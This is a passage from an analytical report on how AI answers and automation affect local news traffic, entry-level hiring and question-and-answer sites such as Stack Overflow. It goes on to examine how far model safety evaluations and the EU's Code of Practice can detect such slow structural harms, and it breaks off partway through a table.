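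The measured decline also depends on the starting month. *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that American visits to about 100 leading news sites fell by around 30% from a peak in November 2024 to August 2026. The US presidential election took place in that peak month, so visits would have fallen afterwards even without AI.

A fall in total traffic can also reflect people using Google less because they ask a chatbot instead, which the experiment and the Wikipedia comparison were not designed to measure. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla and colleagues of 2,041 Americans who started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. For about five months they searched as much as before, then their use of search engines fell by 21.7%. A study that followed them for only three months would have missed the decline. Traffic to the 500 largest websites did not fall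 significantly, but traffic to the mostly small sites that made up the bottom quarter of all traffic fell by 41.8%. The comparison group was people who had not yet started using a chatbot, and they may have differed from the new users in other ways.

### France, where Overviews arrived late

Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, later than in Britain, which gave researchers another chance to compare countries. Smyrnaios (2026), in *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?*, followed seven French and six British news sites. By September, the median French site had lost 26.4% of its search visits in a year. The median British site, which had had Overviews for longer, lost 31.6%, so the French loss may not be an effect of the launch.

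Total visits to the French sites began falling faster in April, three months before the launch and just after Google changed its ranking algorithm. Smyrnaios therefore finds no separate shock from the launch. But Britain already had Overviews, so if British sites were losing more and more visits to them, comparing the two countries could hide a similar loss in France. Thirteen sites are also too few for a steady estimate, and French search visits went from doing ten points worse than British ones in August to doing better in September.

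Smyrnaios also examined 161 searches that brought visitors to three large French sites. Twelve triggered an Overview, including searches for TV listings, the Paris weather and a French toast recipe, but none was about current events. Searches with an Overview accounted for 19% of all the clicks in September, but 2.9% of the clicks from searches seeking information. Le Figaro received 361,000 clicks that month from people searching for TV listings, compared with 260,000 from its ten biggest information searches combined.

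Smyrnaios concludes that Overviews threaten the useful but unglamorous pages whose advertising helps pay for news. These figures show which clicks are at risk, but they don't measure how many Le Figaro has lost. In the American experiment, Overviews had no clear effect when people were looking for a particular website. However, that estimate was imprecise, and a search for TV listings could count as a question rather than a search for a particular website.

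Ahrefs looked at 963 websites over a shorter period. *AI Overviews* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that the sites' median number of clicks fell by 8.8% between the four weeks before the French launch and the nine days after it. Holidays could explain some of that fall, but they less easily explain why click-through rate, the share of appearances in search results that lead to a click, fell more at sites more exposed to Overviews. The median fall was 23.1% at sites where more than 20% of searches triggered an Overview, and 5.7% across all the sites.

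Le Monde, by contrast, reported no sudden loss of audience about seven weeks after the launch. Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far* explains that Le Monde's chief executive was describing total audience and gave no breakdown of visits from search. Le Monde's apps supplied 36% of its traffic in August. If search supplied half of the rest, or about 32% of the total, losing 5% of search visits would reduce Le Monde's audience by less than 2%, too small a drop to notice in August.

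France's media regulator, Arcom, had estimated that Overviews cost publishers 33% to 38% of search traffic in other European countries. On the same assumptions, a loss of that size would have reduced Le Monde's total audience by 11% or 12%. Le Monde's experience is therefore some evidence that it did not lose that much search traffic in the first weeks, but it is not evidence against a small loss.

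The head of audience at the Swiss newspaper Le Temps told De Marchi (2026), in *Bérengère Farcot (Le Temps)*, that the click-through rate on news searches had fallen by 40% since Overviews arrived, while the newspaper's total audience was stable.

### Google's objections

Google's main reply is that websites as a whole have not lost clicks. Its *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, published in August 2025, describes total clicks on ordinary results as "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, but gives no numbers for this claim.

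Even if the claim is true, a stable total can include large losses for some sites. Search specialists quoted in *Google told to 'stop the BS'* (Tobitt, 2025) argued that any stability mostly benefited Reddit and Google's own YouTube. The total also doesn't show how many clicks sites would have received without Overviews. If each search produces 16% fewer clicks, 19% more searches would keep the total the same, but publishers might have had 19% more visits if Google had never added Overviews.

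Google argues that Overviews make people search more. In the experiment, users with the summaries hidden made about five fewer searches each, out of 98, which is consistent with Google's claim. But the margin of error runs from about 22 fewer to 12 more, so the experiment doesn't establish that there was no change. The click totals are more informative because they already include clicks from any extra searches. Over two weeks, the average control user made 16 clicks from searches that triggered an Overview. Users with the summaries hidden made 7.6 more, so any extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks.

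The company also says that the remaining clicks are better, coming from people who do not immediately go back to the results page. Agarwal and Sen tested this in the June revision by measuring how often visitors used the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups, so the clicks lost to Overviews do not seem to have been worthless.

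Google has better evidence for its claim that some reported losses began before Overviews. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* found that 36 of 50 information sites lost traffic between March 2022 and March 2025, and Overviews existed for less than a third of that time. This is a good objection to publishers' charts that start in 2022, but it doesn't affect the experiment, because both groups searched during the same weeks.

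In *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, Southern (2026) reports that Google also disputes the referral measure in the Wikipedia study. That measure, Wikimedia's monthly count of visits from search engines, is limited because it combines Google with its competitors and does not record whether a search showed an Overview. But an error that affected English, German and French by the same proportion would cancel out of the comparison. Something else could have produced the 5% fall only if it changed the English count differently from the others at about the time of the launch. The experiment, which did not use this measure, also found a fall in clicks.

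Since the experiment ended in February 2026, Google has put more links inside the answers and added previews of websites, according to Hutchinson (2026), *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*. These changes may help, but clicks on links in the answers would have to increase several times over to replace what publishers lost.

Google could settle much of this argument by publishing its own data. Agarwal told Seufert that the company must have run a similar experiment internally, on far more people. Google has an incentive to publish a favourable result, so the fact that it hasn't published one is weak evidence that the result was unfavourable, though it may also keep such tests private for commercial reasons.

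### From lost clicks to lost revenue

None of these studies measured how clicks affected a publisher's finances. The table lists the data needed to calculate this, with illustrative values for an imaginary regional newspaper. The last column shows who holds the real values.

| Input | Illustrative value | Basis | Who has the real figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a month | 2 million | Invented | Publisher |
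| Share from Google search | 40% | Smyrnaios found a third to nearly half at 13 large sites | Publisher |
| Fall in search clicks | 5% or 16% | Rates for trending searches and for the experiment | Google |
| Pages per visit | 1.5 | Invented | Publisher |
| Advertising revenue per thousand pages | $9 or $31 | Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's range, from industry benchmarks | Publisher and its ad technology suppliers |

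With a 16% fall, the newspaper loses 128,000 visits a month, or 192,000 page views. At $31 per thousand pages, that costs it about $71,000 a year, more than the $60,000 reporter's salary used earlier. With a 5% fall and $9 per thousand pages, it loses about $6,500 a year. No one can tell from publicly available data which result is closer to the truth for any particular newspaper.

The calculation leaves out subscriptions. If one in every 5,000 lost visitors would have bought a $100 subscription, the 16% fall would cost the paper another $31,000 a year. The calculation also leaves out payments from AI companies. Le Monde has content agreements with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, but a regional paper may have none.

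There is little direct evidence on revenue. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found display ads on at least half of the pages that Overviews cite, so a lost visit often means a lost chance to show an ad. The advertising technology firm Pubstack reports that the number of ad auctions at 100 large French sites was 12.0% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, and 14.6% lower in August. Overviews were available in France for only the last ten days of July, so most of that decline must have started before they arrived. Pubstack also warns that auction numbers don't directly measure traffic, and they measure income even less directly.

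### Staff and coverage

Evidence on newsroom jobs comes mainly from publishers' own explanations. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, though two of those three years came before AI Overviews. Vox Media blamed the "decimation of search traffic" when it began selling parts of its business in May 2026. Both companies may be right about search, but neither case lets us separate the effect of AI answers from the effects of changes in Google's rankings or a weak advertising market. Djourelova and colleagues compared staffing at newspapers more and less exposed to Craigslist, but nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for AI Overviews.

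There also seems to be no causal study of coverage, which could change even if no one loses a job. In the AOP's figures, visits from Google to guides and how-to articles fell by more than 20% in a quarter, while visits to ordinary news reports fell by 4% and visits to opinion pieces rose by 4%. Reeves suggests that publishers consider giving their reporting more of a human touch. An editor who follows the traffic might move a reporter from council meetings to a weekly column, because a summary can easily replace a plain account of a budget vote. The newspaper would still have as many journalists as before, so a count of its staff would miss the change.

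## Applying the same methods to jobs and shared knowledge sites

Newspapers watch town councils as a by-product of selling news and advertising. Similarly, firms that hire beginners train future experts as a by-product of getting routine work done. A junior accountant who has checked a few thousand invoices can spot a false one. If an AI system checks the invoices instead, the firm saves a salary, but ten years later the profession may have fewer people who can tell when the system is wrong.

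The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists labour-market impacts as a systemic risk. Lost training is a better candidate for a structural harm than lost job offers. A beginner who loses a job offer to a cheaper machine is in much the same position as a baker who loses customers to a rival. Training also benefits later employers and clients, and a firm that stops hiring beginners has no reason to count that benefit. Beginners get some of the value themselves and may accept low pay in return, so the externality is smaller than the full value of the training.

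### A 19% gap among young workers

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from the ADP payroll records behind the Canaries Dashboard. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by how much AI could affect them and divided them into fifths. Their main measure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks that make up each occupation. A task counts in full if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, and counts as half if that would require extra software built around the chatbot. For example, if a chatbot alone could halve the time for four of an occupation's ten tasks, and two more would need the extra software, the occupation's exposure score is (4 + 0.5 ×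 2) ÷ 10, or 0.5.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. It therefore stood 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

The 19% is a gap in employment between more and less exposed occupations, and such a gap can open without anyone losing a job. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 young people, and five move from the more exposed one to the other. Employment is then 95 and 105, a gap of almost 10%, though everyone is still employed. Some of the real gap may have come from such moves, since total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%. The training problem would remain, because a young person who becomes a roofer instead of an accountant doesn't learn accountancy.

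Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, so firms still needed workers in them. The gap among young workers came from differences in hiring, since those in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or be dismissed. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. Base pay hardly diverged, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

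Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its chatbot, Claude. These data separate requests that hand a task over to Claude (automation) from requests for help with a person's own work. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation, but it was not associated in this way with use that helps people work. The data cover only one company's chatbot, but the distinction is useful because a general aversion to hiring office workers would not obviously be stronger in jobs with more automation.

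### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

More exposed occupations differ from less exposed ones in many other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences in a separate comparison of the most and least exposed fifths.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth at ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17 points |
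| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8 points, not statistically significant |

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms often hire less when borrowing costs more. But occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for this sensitivity doesn't change the gap. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, though, so it may not capture how a software firm or a bank responded in 2022.

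Over-hiring during the pandemic could also explain a later fall. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022. A correction should have stopped there, but relative employment fell by about another 17 points. The results are similar excluding computer occupations, and only slightly weaker excluding technology firms.

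Education is the hardest factor to interpret. If AI is good at what people learn at college, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's own effect, so the unadjusted estimate of 18 points is better. The adjusted estimate of 9 points is better if school and college closures left recent graduates less prepared, because the unadjusted one would attribute that effect of the pandemic to AI. The data cannot separate these explanations well because graduates make up no more than 35% of any of the least exposed occupations.

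A general reluctance to hire is another possible cause. Firms have been hiring and dismissing fewer people, which hurts those who do not yet have a job. People in exposed occupations often start work at 22 or later, after college, so a hiring slump might hit them more at that age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, so the slump is less likely to be the whole explanation.

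The size of the gap may not apply to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not distinguishable from zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where recent changes to the survey's weighting account for part of the difference. Young people may also have found work at small new firms, which the ADP sample largely misses.

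Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. That caution seems right about the size of the effect, but the effect's timing and its concentration among young workers in automated jobs make it more likely than not that AI played some role.

### Different answers in France and Canada

The French evidence is partly consistent with this. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to generative AI. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

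Contract endings fell too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Beginners could still have fewer openings. Suppose a firm has 100 junior staff, and 20 leave and 20 join each year. If both numbers fall to 14, the firm still has 100 juniors, but six fewer newcomers get in each year. Those who stay get more practice, so the firm might produce as many experts as before, from a smaller group.

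Remote work is also hard to rule out as a cause in France. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and notes that jobs people can do remotely also tend to be easier to automate.

Statistics Canada reached a more negative conclusion. As CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports, its economists used the national Labour Force Survey and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in the jobs most open to replacement by AI slipped from 3.2% to 3.0% between mid-2022 and mid-2026. In jobs with low exposure it fell from 4.0% to 3.3%. A simple difference-in-differences therefore has the opposite sign from the American result:

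(3.0 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 4.0) = +0.5 percentage points

Tahsin Mehdi, one of the economists, pointed to American tariffs, swings in immigration and rapid population growth as other influences. Some of these may have hit jobs with low exposure to AI harder, hiding an effect of AI on more exposed jobs. The age range also matters, because it includes teenagers with summer jobs in cafés who have not started professional careers. The hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people then.

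An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown since ChatGPT's release regardless of exposure. But the Bank of Canada, using the same survey, estimated that in 2015–19 unemployed people from an occupation fully exposed to AI were 2.2 percentage points less likely to find work than those from an occupation with no exposure, and that by 2025 the gap was 13.9 points. No real occupation is at either extreme. Between occupations with exposure scores of 0.2 and 0.4, the same estimate implies that the gap widened by about 2.3 points.

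The two Canadian results can both be true. A firm that hires an accountant away from a rival may keep the hiring rate up without helping unemployed accountants. The Bank also compared 2025 with the years before the pandemic, so the gap it found includes the effects of anything that changed between 2019 and ChatGPT's release.

The evidence for a general hiring slump in Canada is stronger than the evidence that AI contributed to it. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the country's youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. According to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*, an Irish government report found that adjustment to AI had come mainly through hiring and entry rather than dismissals. A hiring slump and AI can therefore have similar effects on employment data, and dismissals are a poor early indicator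 of either.

### Data that could settle the disagreement

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Researchers could check this with little effort by rerunning the Canadian analysis for people aged 22 to 25 with the American exposure scores, and by calculating hiring rates for everyone under 30 from the ADP data. If the results still differed, differences between the countries or samples would be the more likely reason.

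Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would frequently record the age and occupation of every employee in the country. Such data would show whether young people missing from large firms had found similar work at small ones. Surveys include too few people of any one age in any one occupation to show this reliably.

To isolate AI's effect on employment, researchers would need complete employment records and also need to know when each firm began using AI and for which tasks. ADP anonymises the firms in its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states by their use of Claude. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states that used Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that used it least. But states and firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in other ways. For example, a firm might buy AI tools because it already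 plans to cut junior posts. A software supplier could avoid this problem by randomising which customers get a new automation tool first, though a few months' head start might be too short to change hiring plans.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (French Treasury, DG Trésor, 2026) reasonably concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

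### From lost hiring to lost training

None of these studies measures training. Suppose an occupation takes on 100 beginners a year, and 60 of them become experts after eight years. If it takes on 80 instead, it will have 48 new experts eight years later, unless a larger share of beginners stay. If 75% stayed instead of 60%, there would still be 60. A fall in hiring that began in 2023 might therefore not reduce the supply of experts until 2031, if at all.

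Payroll data could show earlier whether young people are only starting later or never getting in. If they are only starting later, the shortfall should remain among 22- to 25-year-olds and disappear as each group gets older. If they never get in, it should follow them into their late twenties. In the ADP data, employment growth at ages 26 to 30 was about 5 to 7 points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, depending on the sample, but only the larger estimate is statistically significant. The gap is worth watching, although this age group still includes many people who started work before ChatGPT.

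Researchers could also measure learning directly by testing second-year accountants, without AI help, on a set of accounts containing known errors, and repeating the test with each new intake. Firms' records of who reviews whose work would show whether juniors still get feedback from experienced colleagues. This feedback matters because Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI more easily replaces knowledge people can write down than knowledge they gain through practice and mentoring.

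A fall in the number of experts would not by itself prove harm, because AI might also reduce the need for them. Better evidence would be unfilled senior posts and rising pay for experience, together with more serious mistakes, at the firms or in the occupations that had cut junior hiring most. The tests would also have to allow for the possibility that AI becomes part of the remedy, since a beginner who can question an AI tutor all day might learn in four years what used to take eight.

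### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Question-and-answer websites also produce a public benefit as a by-product. A programmer who asks on Stack Overflow why a program crashes wants to fix that program, but the answer stays online for everyone who has the same problem later. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer may be just as good, but nobody else can find it.

UCLA Anderson Review names Stack Overflow among the visible casualties of chatbots in 2023, along with the homework-help company Chegg, whose share price collapsed that May. Both served people who were quick to adopt chatbots. In the study by Padilla and colleagues, new chatbot users made far fewer searches containing question words, but searched for particular websites by name about as often as before. Sites that people visit mainly for answers are therefore at greater risk of losing visitors than sites they visit for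 their own sake.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, which made the comparison with Russian, Chinese and mathematics sites described earlier, estimated that ChatGPT reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by about 16%. A later version estimated a reduction of about 25% within six months.

The comparison sites were less exposed to ChatGPT because it was not officially available in Russia or China and was then poor at mathematics. But some people got around the blocks, and some students must have used it for mathematics homework, so the true loss may be larger than the estimate. Other causes could bias the estimate in either direction. For example, the war in Ukraine may have changed how much Russian programmers posted.

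The number of questions on Stack Overflow has kept falling since then. Researchers could not repeat the study today with the same comparison groups, because Chinese programmers now have capable chatbots and, as Bengio and colleagues report, leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Data from the months just after ChatGPT's release may remain the best evidence.

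UCLA Anderson Review reports that Wikipedia, by contrast, seemed unaffected in 2023, perhaps because early chatbots invented facts and people still wanted a source they could trust. In 2025 its human page views were roughly 8% lower than the year before, which the Wikimedia Foundation blamed on generative AI and social media. But page views only measure reading, and an encyclopaedia can lose readers for some time before its editors start to leave.

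### Duplicate questions and new knowledge

A 25% fall in posts may do the public almost no harm. Many questions on such sites repeat earlier ones, and a chatbot that answers a common beginner's question saves the volunteers trouble. The harm comes from losing questions that nobody had answered before.

Suppose a site gets 1,000 questions a week, 900 repeats and 100 new ones, and the total falls to 750. If only repeats disappear, the site still gets 100 new questions a week, and their share rises from 10% to about 13%. If both kinds fall by a quarter, the site loses 25 new questions a week, and their share stays at 10%. Good new questions tend to earn more votes, so average votes should rise if only repeats disappear.

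The Stack Overflow study found no significant change in votes and a fall in posts among both experienced and inexperienced users. Both findings suggest that the site lost more than duplicate posts. The evidence is indirect because votes also depend on how many people remain to vote. If the number of voters fell along with the number of questions, average quality could have risen without a change in votes.

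A more direct test would use software released after a chatbot's training cutoff. Old posts cannot answer questions about problems that are new to that version, so a fall in questions about it would be more worrying than a fall in questions about ten-year-old software. Researchers could then check how long it takes for a working fix to appear anywhere in public, including the software's own documentation and bug reports. If fixes appear as quickly as before, programmers are still sharing them publicly, only in different places. The public has lost some access to this knowledge if fixes take longer to appear, or if programmers keep solving the same problem separately in private chats.

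A similar test would suit open-source projects that give their software away and fund the work by selling extras to people who visit their documentation. A coding assistant can use the software without sending anyone to the site, so a project could become more popular while earning less. A fair test would compare projects funded this way with equally popular ones funded by sponsors, and count downloads as well as visits. A founder's account of falling income would have the same weakness as a single publisher's story about lost clicks.

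### News, jobs and knowledge sites compared

Researchers have measured different parts of the causal chain in each sector.

| | Local news | Beginners' jobs | Question-and-answer sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-measured effect | Fewer clicks when AI Overviews appear | Fewer young workers hired in exposed jobs | Fewer posts after ChatGPT's release |
| Comparison group | Randomly chosen users who see no summaries | Less exposed occupations and older workers | Foreign and mathematics sites |
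| Main weakness | Short experiment, with no data on publishers' income | Education and a general hiring slump | People could use ChatGPT in the comparison groups too |
| Later links | Staff cuts known mainly from publishers' own accounts | No measure of training | Only indirect evidence on new knowledge |
| Public harm | Measured after newspaper closures, not after AI answers | Shortage of experts, which may take a decade to appear | Slower or repeated problem-solving, not yet measured |
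| Possible substitute | Nonprofit newsrooms and newsletters | Later entry, or faster learning with AI | Reddit, documentation and chatbots |

The evidence that AI caused the first change is strongest for news, because the summaries were shown to people at random. News is also the only one of the three sectors where earlier shocks, such as Craigslist, show what can happen later in the causal chain. Researchers have much better data on employment than on newsroom staffing, but they have no comparison group that clearly isolates AI's effect on jobs.

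Substitutes are also harder to judge in some sectors than in others. Anyone can check whether a nonprofit newsroom covers the council by reading its articles. A chatbot can replace Stack Overflow for the person asking without adding to what the public knows, so a survey of satisfied programmers would miss the loss. Surveys could also miss losses in training, because beginners who finish their work faster with AI may not know what they have failed to learn.

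Knowledge sites may be the quickest place to test a whole chain. Questions, answers, software releases and many bug reports are public and dated, so researchers could follow a problem from its first appearance to its first published fix without waiting for a company's permission. The test for accountants would take years and need firms willing to let outsiders examine their staff.

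## What safety evaluations of models can and cannot detect

The studies of news, jobs and knowledge sites all began after the products were public. AI developers test their models before release, and if those tests could detect structural harms, the warning might come years earlier.

### What a model evaluation measures

In a model evaluation, the evaluator gives an AI model questions or tasks, scores its responses and compares the score with a threshold. To test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, for example, the evaluator might give it access to a test network and count the machines it breaks into. Some evaluations measure capability, or what the model can do when someone tries to get its best performance with good tools and no safeguards. Others measure propensity, or what the model tends to do, such as deceiving a user without being told to.

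In some evaluations, called human uplift studies, researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well each group does a task. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, uses a similar comparison in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. Such a test has a counterfactual, but only for one person's task, so it doesn't measure what happens to a market when millions of people get the same help.

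Evaluations are also short compared with the time some structural harms take to develop. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas newspaper closures took about three years to have their full effect on borrowing costs.

### Why the harm is not a property of the model

As an invented example, suppose a town's residents ask 10,000 questions a month that the local newspaper's website could answer. One model, used in several products, could answer some of them.

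| Where the answers appear | Questions answered | Visits lost per answer | Visits lost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid app that 2% of residents use | 200 | 0.3 | 60 |
| The top of a free search page | 4,000 | 0.3 | 1,200 |
| The same page, below the ordinary results | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The newspaper's own website | 500 | −0.1 | −50 (a gain) |

The zero in the third row is based on the browser-extension experiment, in which hiding Overviews that appeared lower on the page made no difference to clicks. Every row involves the same model, so an evaluation would give it the same score in each. But the newspaper's result ranges from a loss of 1,200 visits to a gain of 50, so no score for the model alone can measure the harm.

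The public's loss also depends on how much answers cost to produce. If that cost falls by 90%, a search company can afford to show answers on many more searches, even if the model is no more capable. The loss also depends on what the answers replace, and is small where people already follow the council through a newsletter.

A better score also doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Most evaluators would call a model safer if it invented fewer facts, but people who trust its answers have less reason to check them against the newspaper. If a reader believes an answer, the newspaper loses a visit even when the answer is wrong.

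Context matters just as much for the dangers evaluators already test as it does for structural harms. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen causes no harm if nobody wants to make one. Evaluators handle this with a threat model, a description of how the harm could come about. They assume that attackers exist and test whether the AI supplies what those attackers lack. This works because expertise is scarce and a single capable user might be enough to cause the harm.

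Many models can summarise a news story, but very few companies can put AI summaries in front of most of a country's readers through search. A capability test therefore gives little warning of harm to local news. It may give more warning of harm to entry-level jobs, because an accountancy firm can't hand its invoices to an AI system until the system can check them reliably.

### Economic risk in the EU's Code of Practice

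The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. When it came out in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

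Signatories first compile a list of risks that might be systemic. They must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include risks to economic security and democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. A developer could put the loss of local news on the list. The developer must also consider how quickly people are adopting AI, which is more relevant to newspapers than any benchmark.

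The developer then decides which of these risks are systemic. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk to local news probably wouldn't qualify, because summarising a story about the swimming pool doesn't take an advanced model. Samwald and colleagues also list characteristics that count towards a risk being systemic, such as growing with a model's reach or being hard to reverse. The risk to local news fits both well, but they cannot make up for a missing link to advanced capabilities. A developer would find it harder to exclude the automation of beginners' work, which depends on what the best models can do.

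Four risks skip this process, because Appendix 1.4 requires every signatory to treat them as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Manipulation is the closest of these to the newspaper example, because it could undermine democratic processes. But manipulation means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour, which doesn't happen when a search engine gives a true answer and the newspaper loses a visit.

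A developer that accepted an economic risk as systemic could choose a suitable way to measure it. Signatories must define tiers based on capabilities for the four specified risks, but they may use different criteria for any other risk if such tiers are unsuitable. A search company could, for example, limit how far its referrals to small newspapers may fall. The Code also lists a model's release strategy, its number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment among the sources of risk. The rules therefore allow developers to assess economic harm, but in practice each developer decides whether to look for it.

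Some of the lighter procedures could also miss economic effects. A new model can qualify for less testing if it scores no higher than an older model that has already passed and no materially different risk is foreseeable. The developer has to compare characteristics such as capabilities and safeguards, but not price, although a much cheaper model might be used much more widely.

### Monitoring and incident reports

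Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories monitor a model after release by gathering information on its capabilities, propensities and "effects". If they build the model into their own products, they have to monitor it there too. Suggested methods include talking regularly to affected groups and supporting outside research. A search company could partly satisfy the measure by meeting publishers and funding a study of their traffic.

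But the monitoring is meant to check whether systemic risks are still acceptable, so a risk the developer has already ruled out may get no attention. The Code also guarantees outside evaluators access to the most capable version of the model, to a version with few safeguards and, where available, to the model's written reasoning. This is the wrong access for detecting slow structural harms. A researcher studying newspapers, for example, would need referral figures.

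Incident reporting fits structural harm even less well. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights obligations or serious harm to health, property or the environment. These periods start when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so a slow harm would not automatically miss the deadline. But the developer must also give at least approximate start and end dates for the incident and describe the outputs that led to it. If a newspaper lost its council reporter after a model gave 50,000 correct answers, there would be no faulty output to describe and no obvious start date.

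The Code's text had not changed by August 2026, but enforcement had begun. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that legislators amended the Act itself in 2026. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

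So far, the Commission's known questions are mostly about events. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are reasonable priorities after a year in which AI systems attacked European computer networks, but the answers will not cover publishers.

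At a July 2026 meeting with the Code's signatories, the AI Office explained how analysing the use of models after release could help developers assess systemic risk, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such analysis could at least show which kinds of work people are handing to AI.

The Act attaches some duties to particular uses rather than to models. Uuk reports that from December 2027 certain organisations will have to assess how a "high-risk" system would affect fundamental rights before deploying it, and update the assessment if the use changes. But answering questions on a search page is not a listed high-risk use, and a rights assessment would not necessarily cover a newspaper's income.

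### What developers' own frameworks leave out

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it complies with the Code, covers only the four specified risks. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The single-incident condition would exclude most structural harms, however large they became. For example, Rebuild Local News put the extra interest paid by places without newspapers at $1.1 billion a year. Even if AI caused a cost that large, it would come from thousands of separate bond sales rather than a single incident.

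OpenAI similarly considers many manipulation risks, such as influence campaigns, better suited to monitoring after release than to model evaluations beforehand. If evaluations before release are a poor way to detect influence campaigns, which have an organiser the company can catch and ban, they are unlikely to detect a harm that arises from ordinary use.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which remains in use alongside the new one, defines severe harm more broadly, to include hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. But the company tracks a risk most closely only if it meets five criteria. The last two columns are rough judgements of how well structural harms would meet them.

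| Criterion | Loss of local news | Shortage of trained experts |
|---|---|---|
| There is a plausible causal path to severe harm | Yes, to some harm | Yes |
| Capability evaluations can closely track the potential for harm | No | Partly |
| The harm could be severe | Probably not | Possibly, across many professions |
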